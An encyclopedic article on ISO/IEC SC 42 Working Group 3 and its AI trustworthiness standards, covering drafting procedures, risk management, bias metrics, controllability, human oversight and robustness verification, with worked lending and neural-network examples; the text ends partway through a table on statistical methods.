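# ISO/IEC SC 42 Working Group 3 and its standards for trustworthy AI

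## The working group, its procedures and its definition of trustworthiness

Working Group 3 (WG 3) writes international documents on the trustworthiness of AI systems. They cover how organisations can manage the systems' risks, test their robustness, explain their outputs and keep people in control of them. WG 3 is part of SC 42, the artificial intelligence subcommittee of Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run JTC 1 together to handle information technology, and its members are national standards bodies such as DIN in Germany and ANSI in the United States. SC 42 dates from 2017. ANSI runs its secretariat, and ISO lists Wael Diab as its chair until the end of 2027.

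### Origins and officers

SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. A committee history by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) records that the delegates set up one working group, for foundational standards, and three study groups, including one on trustworthiness. That study group delivered a report on robustness. At the next plenary, in Sunnyvale, California, in October 2018, SC 42 accepted the report, created WG 3 and gave it the study group's unfinished work. WG 3 started with three projects: TR 24027 on bias, TR 24028 on trustworthiness in general and TR 24029-1 on the robustness of neural networks.

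David Filip of Ireland convened the study group and then WG 3. He still holds the post, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) include his appointment for 2025–2027. The Irish standards body, NSAI, also supplies the group's secretary, Aditya Mohan.

### Who drafts and who votes

Each country has one vote. Diab (2024), in *Overview of the AI Standards Program and Novel Ecosystem Approach*, counted 64 nations in SC 42, 39 as participating members and 25 as observers. Individual experts, who normally take part through their national body, write the documents. Filip (2024), in *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report*, counted 41 teleconferences between the plenaries of April and October 2024.

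The experts can only make recommendations, though. In October 2024 WG 3 proposed a project on assessing the reliability of AI systems. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States objected and three other countries abstained, but ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 still sent the proposal to a twelve-week ballot. The proposal passed, and by June 2026 ISO listed it as a working draft, TS 25570.

### One project, step by step

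ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), number 42105, went through these stages:

1. Preliminary work item. Experts explored the idea under the number 18966, with no commitment to publish anything.
2. New project ballot. SC 42 agreed in April 2023 to ask the national bodies whether they wanted the project. They approved it on 20 August 2023.
3. Working draft. WG 3's experts wrote and rewrote the text among themselves for more than a year.
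4. Committee draft. On 20 December 2024 ISO/IEC opened a ballot in which the national bodies of SC 42 could comment.
5. Draft International Standard (DIS). ISO/IEC opened a twelve-week vote on 24 November 2025. Germany ran a public enquiry alongside it until 16 February 2026.
6. Final draft (FDIS). The project had reached this stage by June 2026.

Filip listed the original target dates as February 2025 for the DIS and March 2026 for publication, so the DIS vote opened about nine months late.

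The committee draft needs consensus in the committee. The DIS and the final draft each then need approval from at least 75% of the member bodies casting a vote (ISO, 2026). Other ballots have their own rules, and Filip's report includes some of the counts. A ballot on whether to propose a project about the risks of generative AI received 23 votes for and 6 against, with 11 abstentions. Filip reported this as a 79.3% mandate, which excludes the abstentions (23 of 29). The final vote on TS 12791, on treating unwanted bias, was 28 to 1, again with 11 abstentions. More than a quarter of the countries abstained both times, so approval can rest on a narrower base than the percentages suggest.

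### What an organisation can comply with

WG 3 publishes three types of document, which people often confuse by calling them all "ISO standards". A Technical Report (TR) provides information and contains no requirements, so nobody can comply with one. A Technical Specification (TS) covers a subject that is not yet settled enough for a full standard, and it can contain requirements. An International Standard has passed the DIS vote, but this approval does not make it binding. ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management and the coming 42105 are both International Standards that offer only guidance, so an organisation can use them but an auditor could not certify it against them. The SC 42 standard that does support certification, the management system standard ISO/IEC 42001, came from WG 1.

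Filip's report lists the need for standards with verifiable requirements that could support regulation as one of the group's key issues. One project that does aim to set requirements is ISO/IEC 25029, on "AI-enhanced nudging", the use of AI to steer people's choices. Its scope originally included processes for self-assessment and third-party audits, but WG 3 removed that wording to keep the standard neutral about whether the developer, a customer or an outside auditor checks conformity.

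### The definition of trustworthiness

WG 3's first publication was TR 24028, *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2020). Its official preview defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". A JTC 1 advisory group proposed the same wording for all of information technology in 2019, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026). The advisory group's successor, JTC 1/WG 13, is also called "Trustworthiness". It writes general concepts and vocabulary for information technology and leaves AI-specific documents to SC 42 and its WG 3.

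Nearly everyone's expectations count, because TR 24028 defines a stakeholder as any person, group or organisation that can affect a decision or activity, is affected by it, or merely believes it is affected. With a system that scores loan applications, for example, the bank wants few defaults, a rejected applicant wants a reason and a fair chance, and a regulator wants records. These expectations can conflict, and the definition has no rule for ranking them. According to one note, the relevant characteristics depend on the context, the sector and the technology. Another note gives twelve examples of such characteristics, including reliability, security, privacy, safety and transparency. Fairness is not on the list, although clause 5.2 treats it as part of trustworthiness for systems based on machine learning. This is not strictly a contradiction, because the list is open-ended. Whoever applies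 the definition therefore has to decide which characteristics matter and how to weigh conflicting expectations.

"Verifiable" is the more demanding word. The same list of definitions describes verification as confirming, through objective evidence, that a system fulfils specified requirements, so an expectation must become a written requirement before anyone can verify it. The applicant's wish for fair treatment might become a maximum gap in approval rates between two groups of equally qualified people, which the bank could then measure on past applications. But a system could pass every check against a specification that missed what people wanted. TR 24028 distinguishes verification (the developers built the system right) from validation (they built the right system), and the definition of trustworthiness mentions only verification.

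The report defines trust separately from trustworthiness, as the confidence of a user or other stakeholder that a system will behave as intended. People can have that confidence in a system that does not deserve it. According to Clause 5.2, the non-technical public may come to trust an AI system through a "subjective pedagogical explanation" of its behaviour, without objective verification.

The definition of trustworthiness has lasted better than most others in TR 24028. SC 42's later vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, kept the 2020 wording almost unchanged. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3's *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*, a working page that compares terms across documents, marks many of the report's other definitions as early versions, now deprecated. For example, the definition of bias changed from "favouritism" to a "systematic difference in treatment", which does not imply blame.

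### From threats to countermeasures

The body of TR 24028 has two main parts. The contents list in the preview shows that clause 8 covers what can go wrong, starting with attacks such as data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), adversarial attacks (inputs built to make a model err) and model stealing. It then covers privacy threats, bias, unpredictability, opaqueness, and mistakes in specifying, building and using a system. Clause 9 covers countermeasures: transparency, explanation, points at which a person can step in, bias reduction, privacy protection, functional safety and testing.

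Clause 5.4 describes the risk management procedure, which ISO/IEC take from the general risk standard ISO 31000. An organisation identifies its stakeholders and what they stand to lose, then turns each vulnerability into a "control objective". For each objective it picks possible controls, and for each control a set of measures that suit its policy and circumstances. If the worry is opaqueness, for instance, the controls might be transparency measures. The organisation then tests and revises the whole arrangement.

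TR 24028 is also meant for standards writers, and one of its stated goals is to help them find gaps. The preview includes an example. The existing data quality model, ISO/IEC 25012, has 15 characteristics, but none for bias in the data used to develop an AI system. WG 3's later documents follow the headings of clause 9 fairly closely, with separate projects on explanation, controllability, bias, robustness and functional safety.

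TR 24028 contains no scale for grading trustworthiness. Its scope clause excludes "the specification of levels of trustworthiness", so a claim that a system "meets TR 24028" or has a certain grade under it is meaningless. This exclusion fits the definition, since a single scale would need fixed weights for characteristics whose importance varies with context. Grading is still at the feasibility stage. In July 2026, six years after TR 24028, ISO and IEC published *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics* (TR 42106), whose abstract describes a study of whether graded benchmarks are feasible if they take account of a system's complexity and context of use. In 2024, Filip reported that the group was exploring a possible normative sequel, in connection with an early-stage idea for "trustworthiness fact labels".

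### Societal concerns

SC 42's programme originally excluded "societal concerns". At the 2018 Beijing meeting, delegates asked for this exclusion to be removed. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's summary of their resolution, they called the term very broad, with meanings both inside and outside JTC 1's scope, and asked JTC 1 to forward the request to ISO's Technical Management Board. By October 2018 SC 42 was assigning the subject to WG 3 and WG 4 "for now", and in April 2019 it approved a WG 3 project dedicated to it.

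The result was TR 24368, published in 2022. According to the official abstract in iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3* catalogue, it gives a high-level overview of ethical and societal concerns, provides information on principles, processes and methods, and surveys relevant International Standards. It is "not intended to advocate for any specific set of values". This was probably the only kind of ethics document that so many countries could agree on. But because TR 24368 does not rank values, it does not fill the gap in the definition left by TR 24028, which does not rank stakeholders.

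WG 3 has since moved from writing overviews towards giving advice. TS 22443, which gives guidance on addressing these concerns, had reached its final draft by June 2026. TS 25571, a template for documenting the ethical issues of an AI system, was at the committee draft stage. Germany and the United Kingdom had objected to launching the proposal.

### Work with other committees

SC 42 had more than 80 liaisons by late 2024, and four matter most for WG 3.

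SC 27 is JTC 1's subcommittee for information security and privacy. In April 2019 SC 42 asked WG 3 to comment on an SC 27 study of AI's impact on privacy, and since then SC 42 has repeatedly renewed a small group to manage the relationship. WG 3 follows SC 27's projects on security and privacy, so the table below has no security standard.

Cooperation with SC 7, the subcommittee for software engineering, has produced standards documents. A WG 3 proposal on testing led to a joint working group, JWG 2, and to ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), TS 42119-2. WG 3's own quality model, ISO/IEC 25059, extends a family of SC 7 standards. The link to IEEE, the engineers' association, also involves software engineering. TS 42119-2 builds on the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series on software testing, and TR 24028 takes its definition of "system" from another ISO/IEC/IEEE standard.

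Relations with JTC 21, the European committee whose standards are meant to support the EU's AI Act, have been more difficult. The two sides can develop a document together and vote on it in parallel. Filip describes several problems with this arrangement, which mostly concern procedure and software but together have caused a lot of delay. WG 3 moved TS 12791 to a 36-month schedule to make room for a second vote with JTC 21. The draft on transparency, ISO/IEC 12792, had to be taken out of ISO's online drafting system because the system could not handle parallel ballots. The nudging standard started in JTC 21 and came to WG 3 on an 18-month timetable. The information about its editor was wrong, and its text had to be transferred by hand. After the experts agreed on major changes, SC 42 doubled the timetable, and publication is now due in April 2027.

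### The documents

DIN's project pages list WG 3 as responsible for ISO/IEC 42105 and TR 42106, and iTeh's catalogue lists seven documents from 2020 to 2023 under that group. Filip's report and the SC 42 resolutions cover the other WG 3 entries. Statuses are from ISO's list as of June 2026, except that of TR 42106, which was published in July.

| Number | Type | Year | Subject | Status | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
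| 24028 | TR | 2020 | Overview of trustworthiness | Published | WG 3 |
| 24027 | TR | 2021 | Bias | Published | WG 3 |
| 24029-1 | TR | 2021 | Robustness of neural networks: overview | Published | WG 3 |
| 24368 | TR | 2022 | Ethical and societal concerns | Published | WG 3 |
| 23894 | Standard | 2023 | Risk management | Published | WG 3 |
| 24029-2 | Standard | 2023 | Robustness: formal methods | Published | WG 3 |
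| 25059 | Standard | 2023 | Quality model | Published; second edition at DIS | WG 3 |
| 5469 | TR | 2024 | Functional safety | Published | WG 3, with IEC SC 65A |
| 25058 | TS | 2024 | Quality evaluation | Published; under revision | WG 3 |
| 8200 | TS | 2024 | Controllability | Published | WG 3 |
| 12791 | TS | 2024 | Treatment of unwanted bias | Published | WG 3 |
| 6254 | TS | 2025 | Explainability | Published | WG 3 |
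| 12792 | Standard | 2025 | Transparency taxonomy | Published | WG 3 |
| 42106 | TR | 2026 | Differentiated benchmarking | Published | WG 3 |
| 42105 | Standard | – | Human oversight | Final draft | WG 3 |
| 22443 | TS | – | Guidance on ethical concerns | Final draft | WG 3 |
| 24029-3 | Standard | – | Robustness: statistical methods | DIS | WG 3 |
| 25029 | Standard | – | AI-enhanced nudging | DIS | WG 3 |
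| 25571 | TS | – | Template for ethical issues | Committee draft | WG 3 |
| 25570 | TS | – | Reliability assessment | Working draft | WG 3 |
| 42119-2 | TS | 2025 | Testing: overview | Published | Joint: JWG 2 (SC 7) |
| 42119-3 | TS | – | Testing: verification and validation | Final draft | Joint: JWG 2 (SC 7) |
| 22440, parts 1–3 | TS | – | Functional safety: requirements, guidance, examples | Committee draft | Joint: JWG 4 (IEC SC 65A) |

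## Managing risk, treating bias and keeping people in control

ISO/IEC 23894 is the broadest of WG 3's practical documents, since organisations can use it for any AI-related risk, including biased decisions and loss of control. It consists of AI-specific additions to ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, so readers need both. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it without changes. In the official preview of their edition, ISO/IEC's *Guidance on risk management* (2024), the clause structure is the same as in ISO 31000, and some headings, such as "Implementation" and "Evaluation", are followed only by a sentence referring the reader to that standard.

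### How 23894 adapts ISO 31000

ISO/IEC 23894 adds advice on AI to five of the eight principles in ISO 31000. It adds nothing to the other three, which are that risk management should be integrated, structured and customised. One of the five is that risk management should be dynamic, which matters for AI because some systems keep changing as they learn and laws on AI change often. Another is that it should use the best available information, so the standard advises developers to track how customers use a system. Contracts and intellectual property rights can limit this tracking, and the organisation should take any such limits into account when managing risk.

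Under the framework clause, the governing body decides the organisation's objectives and its overall risk appetite (how much risk it is willing to take), while managers identify, assess and treat the risks. Top management should name people with the authority to act on AI risks. The clause also lists AI-related circumstances to consider. For example, a system that keeps learning after delivery might stop meeting the guarantees in a contract, and staff who rely on AI for decisions can lose their expertise.

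The process then runs as follows. The lender in the examples is an illustration and does not come from the standard.

1. Scope, context and criteria. The organisation documents where it develops or uses AI and decides how to judge whether a risk is significant. A lender might tolerate wrongly rejecting up to 20% of creditworthy applicants.
2. Identification. ISO's risk vocabulary defines this as "finding, recognising and describing risks", including their sources, causes and possible consequences. The lender might notice that its past data include few young applicants.
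3. Analysis. The organisation works out how likely each risk is and how serious the consequences would be. The lender might estimate that the system would wrongly reject 30% of creditworthy young applicants.
4. Evaluation. It compares the result with its criteria. Here 30% is over the limit, so the lender has to act.
5. Treatment. It selects a response and writes a plan for carrying it out. ISO 31000's options range from abandoning the activity to knowingly accepting the risk. The lender might collect more data, or send young applicants' cases to a loan officer.
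6. Monitoring and recording. It checks whether the treatment works and keeps records.

Organisations consult stakeholders throughout the process. According to the contents list, risk identification takes up about three pages of the standard, while analysis, evaluation and treatment together take about two. Organisations commonly keep a register of the risks they find. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) recommends that the register also include the assumptions and methods used to look for risks, so that others can later trace why a risk is missing.

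ISO/IEC want organisations to manage risk with particular care in individual AI projects, because AI can be opaque and unpredictable. Project teams should report problems and lessons to the people who manage risk for the whole organisation.

Three annexes support the process. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* lists eleven AI-related objectives that an organisation should consider, including fairness, privacy, safety, maintainability and environmental impact. It also lists seven sources of risk, such as the level of automation, hardware problems and a lack of transparency. These lists match the subjects of Annexes A and B, and are most useful when identifying risks. Annex C gives an example of how the steps of risk management can line up with the stages of an AI system's life.

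### Whose objectives count

ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) points out that, according to a note to the definition, this effect can be negative, positive or both. In ISO's sense, an unexpectedly accurate system is therefore also a risk. Some other international standards, especially those on safety, use the word only for possible harm, and 23894 includes a warning that this difference often causes confusion.

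The definition also leaves open whose objectives matter, and in 23894 they are the organisation's. If the lender rejects someone who would have repaid, it loses some interest, but the applicant may lose a home. This is a small risk if the lender's only objective is profit, and a larger one if the lender has also made fair treatment an objective.

ISO/IEC 23894 encourages organisations to look beyond their own interests. It lists fairness as an objective and recommends that organisations examine how their systems affect employment, privacy and human rights. It also notes that AI can affect more people than the organisation first expected. But each organisation's governing body decides how much risk to accept, so two lenders could follow the same steps equally carefully and accept very different error rates, unless a law sets a limit for both.

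### What a 42001 certificate covers

Because 23894 is only guidance, organisations that want a certificate turn to ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2023) describes the standard as setting requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving an AI management system, meaning the policies and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI work.

23894 can help with the parts of 42001 that deal with risk. A table in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches clauses of the two standards. For identifying risks, it pairs 42001's clauses 6.1.2 (risk assessment) and 7.5 (documented information) with 23894's clauses 5.4 and 6.4. So an organisation could use the procedure in 23894 to carry out the assessment that 42001 requires, and show the resulting records to an auditor.

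A certificate means that an auditor found the management system to meet 42001's requirements, not that a particular AI system is accurate, fair or safe. A certified lender could still run a scoring system that makes many mistakes, if it had assessed and accepted the risk. Anyone who wants to know about one system needs its test results. They might also ask for an impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42005, which ISO/IEC (2025) present as complementing 42001 and 23894 by focusing on effects on people and society.

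### Bias and how to measure it

TR 24027 provides the vocabulary for bias. Its official preview, ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), distinguishes desired bias from unwanted bias. A credit model's purpose is to treat likely defaulters differently from likely repayers, so that bias is desired. Bias is unwanted when it is not part of the system's objectives, for example if the model favours one ethnic group among equally reliable applicants.

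The report groups the sources of unwanted bias under three headings. Human cognitive biases include confirmation bias and the tendency to favour one's own group. Data bias can come from unrepresentative samples, missing information or how people labelled the examples. Engineering decisions, such as the choice of algorithm or input features, can introduce bias.

The contents list names four fairness metrics. Demographic parity compares groups' approval rates. Equality of opportunity compares true positive rates, the share of qualified people the system approves. Predictive equality compares false positive rates, the share of unqualified people the system approves. Equalized odds requires both rates to match across groups.

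The metrics can disagree about the same system. In this illustrative example, 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and approved | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Unqualified applicants | 50 | 80 |
| Unqualified and approved | 10 (20%) | 16 (20%) |
| Total approved | 50 (50%) | 32 (32%) |

The system satisfies equality of opportunity, predictive equality and equalized odds. It fails demographic parity by 18 percentage points. There is no arithmetical mistake here. A group's approval rate is its qualified share times the true positive rate, plus its unqualified share times the false positive rate. If both groups have the same two error rates, the gap between their approval rates is:

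(difference in qualified shares) × (true positive rate − false positive rate) = (0.5 − 0.2) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.18

The gap disappears only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people, or if the system approves qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make it useless. The lender could reach parity by approving 18 more people in group B, but only four qualified people there still lack a loan, so at least 14 of the new loans would go to unqualified people. The false positive rate in group B would rise from 20% to at least 37.5%.

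All of this assumes that the label "qualified" is accurate. If the label reflects past decisions by prejudiced loan officers, equal error rates only mean that the system reproduces those decisions equally well for both groups.

### Treating bias at each stage

TS 12791 turns this vocabulary into duties for classification systems, which sort cases into categories, and regression systems, which predict numbers. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), went to the national bodies for a vote in June 2024. It follows the system's life cycle:

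- Inception: The organisation identifies the people whom bias could affect and documents the conditions in which the system will operate. It evaluates its data sources and sets acceptance criteria before it evaluates the system. Criteria for outputs must be numerical.
- Design and development: It records why it chose the input features and considers whether any of them act as a proxy for a demographic group. It should not assume that labels are good because humans made them.
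- Verification and validation: It measures data quality for each at-risk group, then tests both the model and the complete system, including with extreme inputs.
- Operation: It keeps suitable logs and decides in advance what would trigger a new round of tests. A move to a new country might be one trigger.
- Disposal: It should keep the documentation and data it would need to investigate old incidents.

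Testing for bias can require information that developers leave out of the training data to avoid bias. In the draft's example of a credit-rating system, the developers exclude gender from the training data but can still collect it separately to check whether the system treats men and women differently. This kind of separate label is mandatory where the available data make it possible to identify an at-risk group.

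The draft also lists technical remedies, such as rebalancing the data or training a model to reduce both errors and a measure of bias. According to one entry, "increasing decision thresholds" tends to give more people a positive outcome. This is true if a lender's score measures the risk of default and the lender approves everyone below the threshold, but a higher threshold has the opposite effect if the score measures the likelihood of repayment. The draft also recommends benchmarks for generative AI, although it covers only classification and regression.

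Neither TR 24027 nor TS 12791 specifies which fairness metric the lender should choose. Under TS 12791, the lender must use "appropriate metrics" from TR 24027 and document its reasons. However, the draft favours comparing errors, because it requires the organisation to compare how correct the outputs are for different groups. If correctness differs, the organisation must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain why. In the example, the lender could set limits on false positive and false negative rates, and the system would treat both groups equally by that standard. The difference in approval rates alone would not require an explanation.

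Under the draft of TS 12791, an organisation that has identified a risk of bias must consider how positive and negative outcomes are distributed across demographic groups. It must also name the stakeholders who took part in the decisions, and they must indicate whether they are satisfied with how the system operates. The draft does not specify what happens if they are not. These requirements make it harder to choose a convenient metric after seeing the results, but a lender that prefers equalized odds and one that prefers demographic parity can both comply.

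### Explanation and disclosure

A rejected applicant who wants to challenge the decision needs to know something about how the system reached it. WG 3 deals with this in TS 6254, on explainability, and ISO/IEC 12792, on transparency. Connected Automated Driving's *Standards List* dates the first to September 2025 and the second to November 2025.

TS 6254 links methods of explanation to different stakeholders' goals. The applicant may want to know what would have changed the decision, while an engineer may want to know whether the model uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity. The methods are commonly sorted by whether they depend on the type of model, a distinction that also appears in TS 12791. A model-specific method uses the model's internal structure, while a model-agnostic one can work from outside, for example by changing an applicant's income and seeing whether the output changes.

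ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy that sorts information about an AI system into defined elements and relates them to the needs of different stakeholders, so that a supplier and a customer can use the same headings.

TS 12791 has more concrete rules on disclosure when one organisation buys data or AI from another. A data provider must disclose where the data came from and the results of its quality checks, including how often the labellers agreed with each other. It should also describe the labellers' working conditions and overall demographics. A technology provider should disclose the system's known limitations and how people should interact with it. Suppliers can withhold some information on legal grounds, but they must justify this and state how much they are withholding.

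These rules mainly benefit the buyer. ISO/IEC 23894 suggests adapting transparency reports to different audiences, but its examples are regulators, business owners and people who evaluate model risk, and don't include people affected by a system's decisions, such as someone refused a loan.

### Controllability

According to ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), the official preview of TS 8200, a system is controllable if it can show its current state to a controller, carry out the controller's instructions and change state as a result. The controller can be any authorised external agent, including another machine.

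TS 8200 describes a system's operation as a series of states. A safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including any state that is uncertain. The worst case is an "out of control state", in which the system can no longer receive or execute workable instructions, perhaps because communication has broken down. Designers should identify the states in advance, but ISO/IEC acknowledge that designers cannot find all of them in a deep learning system, because nobody can fully determine its possible outputs beforehand.

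Safety in this sense is different from working correctly. In one of the document's examples, a system blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant will not repay. This is a failure, but ISO/IEC say it does not mean the system has entered an unsafe state. The applicant would probably call a wrongful rejection an unwanted consequence, so whether the system counts as safe depends, as with risk, on whose wishes are considered.

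In a transfer of control, one controller releases the "control points" and another takes them over. Control points are the parts of the interface through which someone can act on the system, such as a switch or a software function. The handover does not change what the system does until the new controller uses them. It takes time and energy and may affect the surroundings. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 120 metres if the driver needs four seconds to take over. Designers should consider that the system, the controller or both may be uncertain about the situation during the handover, and that some side effects are irreversible.

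### From control to human oversight

TS 8200 calls controllability a "technical prerequisite" of human oversight. ISO/IEC describe the forthcoming ISO/IEC 42105 as an extension of TS 8200 that gives guidance on human control and monitoring of AI systems. It covers the whole life cycle, so oversight in this sense includes more than monitoring a system while it runs.

One objection to human oversight is that people may act too late. TS 8200 treats this mainly as a design problem. A handover should ideally happen within "reasonable" limits of time and complexity, and developers can test whether it does. If no human could react fast enough, the controller could be another machine, such as an automatic brake. This may prevent an accident, but a person no longer makes the decision at the critical moment.

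People may also favour an automated suggestion and ignore contradictory information from other sources, even when that information is correct. TS 12791 calls this tendency automation bias. Better controls do not solve this problem, because a loan officer who can override every decision may still never do so.

The best approach in the documents is to test the people and the system together. Under TS 12791, organisations must, where appropriate, test with users whether the interface reinforces bias, for instance by encouraging them to rely on the system too much. The draft also mentions structured experiments that compare different ways for humans and AI to work together. In the lending example above, the system got 40 of the 200 applications wrong, rejecting 14 qualified people and approving 26 unqualified ones. To run such an experiment, the lender could give all 200 cases to its loan officers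 and count how many of the 40 mistakes they correct and how many of the 160 correct decisions they wrongly overturn.

TS 12791 does not set a pass mark for such a test. It lists "meaningful human oversight" and redress for adverse outcomes among the measures that organisations should consider during operation, but requires neither. Because 42105 will contain only guidance, organisations will still have to decide how many mistakes their human overseers must catch.

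## Testing quality, robustness and functional safety

Organisations can use ISO/IEC 25059, WG 3's quality model, as a checklist when deciding what to test an AI system for. It adapts SQuaRE, SC 7's family of software quality standards, and divides broad characteristics such as reliability and security into smaller ones. Reliability, for example, includes robustness, availability and fault tolerance. The European edition of the 2023 text (ISO/IEC, 2024) has separate clauses for six product characteristics that need special treatment for AI, including robustness, transparency and functional correctness.

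National bodies voted on a draft second edition between December 2025 and March 2026. The draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) adds a model for the quality of AI services, makes environmental sustainability part of performance efficiency, and aligns the rest with newer SQuaRE standards, which brings in safety as a product characteristic. arc42, a software architecture project, already refers to a final draft, but in June 2026 the ISO/IEC project page still showed only the closed vote.

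The draft defines robustness as the degree to which a system can maintain its functional correctness "under any circumstances". Nobody can test for every circumstance, so WG 3's other documents relate robustness to a domain of use, meaning the inputs and conditions for which the system is intended.

TS 25058 gives advice on evaluating each item in the 2023 model. For robustness, ISO/IEC (2024) recommend in the official preview that organisations test the system under normal operating conditions, then under rare and abnormal events, and find its breaking points. They also recommend a backup, such as a manual queue, for outputs whose confidence is too low. The document sets no exact thresholds because these vary between systems.

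TS 17847, on verification and validation, appears to have become TS 42119-3, which has the same title and scope. In the final draft of July 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) describe three approaches that complement testing: formal methods, simulation and evaluation (such as benchmarks and statistical analysis). Simulation is mainly useful where real trials would be dangerous, as with self-driving cars. The draft went back to the committee in October 2025, and ISO/IEC (2026) have since issued a second final draft.

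### Three kinds of evidence

TR 24029-1 is an overview of ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. In its official preview, ISO/IEC (2021) sort the methods into three groups:

- Statistical methods measure performance on datasets. They can show how much accuracy falls when conditions change.
- Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a property holds throughout a domain.
- Empirical methods, such as field trials, rely on observation and expert judgement. Other people may not be able to reproduce the results exactly.

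ISO/IEC recommend no single method, since each covers only part of robustness. All the methods follow the same workflow. The organisation states its robustness goals and metrics, plans the tests, runs them, analyses the results, interprets them and decides whether the system has met the goals. If it has not, the organisation returns to whichever step was deficient. This can mean changing the goals or metrics, so the number of earlier rounds is also relevant when judging the final result.

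Robustness is also different from stability, which means that the output stays the same when the input changes. A network that labels every vehicle "car" is perfectly stable, but its accuracy drops sharply on a road full of lorries. Another network could keep the same accuracy in fog but get different images wrong, so it would be robust in terms of accuracy but unstable.

### What formal methods can prove

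ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods. According to the official preview by ISO/IEC (2023), a user first describes the network as a mathematical model, then states a requirement mathematically, then applies a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The requirement can concern any of four properties:

- Stability: does the output stay the same across a domain? This suits classification. For example, a photo of a car should still get the label "car" if someone rotates it by up to 5 degrees.
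- Sensitivity: how much does the output vary when the inputs vary? This suits networks that predict numbers, and the requirement is usually a limit on the variation.
- Relevance: which inputs influence the output most, and is that order acceptable? A user might check that a network recognises a vehicle by its wheels and not by the background. Experts can disagree about the answer, so ISO/IEC suggest agreeing on a way to settle disputes, such as a vote.
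- Reachability: can a system that acts repeatedly on its surroundings end up in a certain state? For an aircraft's collision avoidance network, that state would be a collision. The proof also needs a model of the environment, and is only as good as that model.

A note to the definition of sensitivity appears to be the wrong way round. According to the note, a more sensitive network is less likely to change its output when a change in the input is informative.

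Most proofs are local, so proving the 5-degree property for one photo does not guarantee it for another. A global property covers every possible input but is harder to specify. An engineer can state valid ranges for an aircraft's speed and altitude, but it is much less clear which combinations of pixels make a valid picture of a road.

### A proof that works and one that fails

Interval propagation is a simple formal method. It calculates a range for each part of the network and passes the ranges forward until it reaches the output. As an illustration, take this small network:

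y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose the network approves something when y is positive. At x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5, y is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, so it approves. Does it still approve if each input can change by up to 0.1?

1. x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. The sum therefore lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and the difference between 0.3 and 0.7. ReLU changes neither range.
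3. The lowest possible y is at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, and the highest is at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

Every value in that range is positive, which proves stability for every input in the domain. Sampling could not prove this, because the domain contains infinitely many inputs.

Now let each input move by up to 0.3. The sum lies between 0.9 and 2.1, and the difference lies between −0.1 and 1.1. ReLU changes the difference's range to 0 to 1.1. The bounds on y are then 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 and 2.1 − 0 = 2.1. The proof fails because this range includes negative numbers.

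But the network is stable here. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, y equals 2x₂, which is at least 0.4. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, both are at least 0.7 and y is their sum, which is above 1.4. The method produced −0.2 because it combined the lowest sum, which occurs at x₁ = 0.7, with the highest difference, which occurs at x₁ = 1.3, and no input can have both values.

In the terms of the draft of TS 42119-3, interval propagation is sound, because any property it confirms does hold, but not complete, because it can fail to confirm a property that holds. A failed proof is therefore not evidence that a network is unstable, and an auditor who sees one should ask for a counterexample.

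There are two ways to fix this proof. One is to split the range of x₁ in half at 1.0 and calculate each half separately. Both halves then have a lower bound of 0.1, which is enough. The other is to use a solver, a program that searches for an allowed input with y at or below zero. The property holds if the solver shows that none exists. Here it has to check only the two cases above, but each extra ReLU can double the number of cases, so a hundred extra ReLUs could produce about 10³⁰ cases. ISO/IEC note that verifying deep networks is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for every large network. Solvers are usually more precise than interval methods but can handle only smaller networks.

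A proof applies only to the network as modelled. Moving the network to a chip with less precise arithmetic changes the calculation slightly, so developers need to check that the proven property still holds.

### Statistical methods

Part 3, ISO/IEC 24029-3, is for cases where a proof is impractical or where users want to explore a wider range of conditions. The December 2025 public draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) distinguishes robustness inside the intended domain from robustness outside it. For a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany, background noise and rare words are in-domain, while Austrian German is out-of-domain. Testing on Austrian speakers lets customers know what to expect, without implying that the product is meant for those speakers.

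A different mix of familiar inputs also counts as out-of-domain. In the draft's example, a recogniser is designed for equal numbers of men and women, but 80% of its users are men. If it gets 96% of men's words and 90% of women's words right (these figures are illustrative), its overall accuracy rises from 93% to 94.8%, although its accuracy for each group is unchanged.

The draft covers five methods:

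| Method | What it measures | How to use the result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Difference in performance between normal and abnormal conditions | Pass if below the threshold |
| Targeted tests | Share of test cases in which the system responds wrongly to a specific change | Pass if below the threshold |
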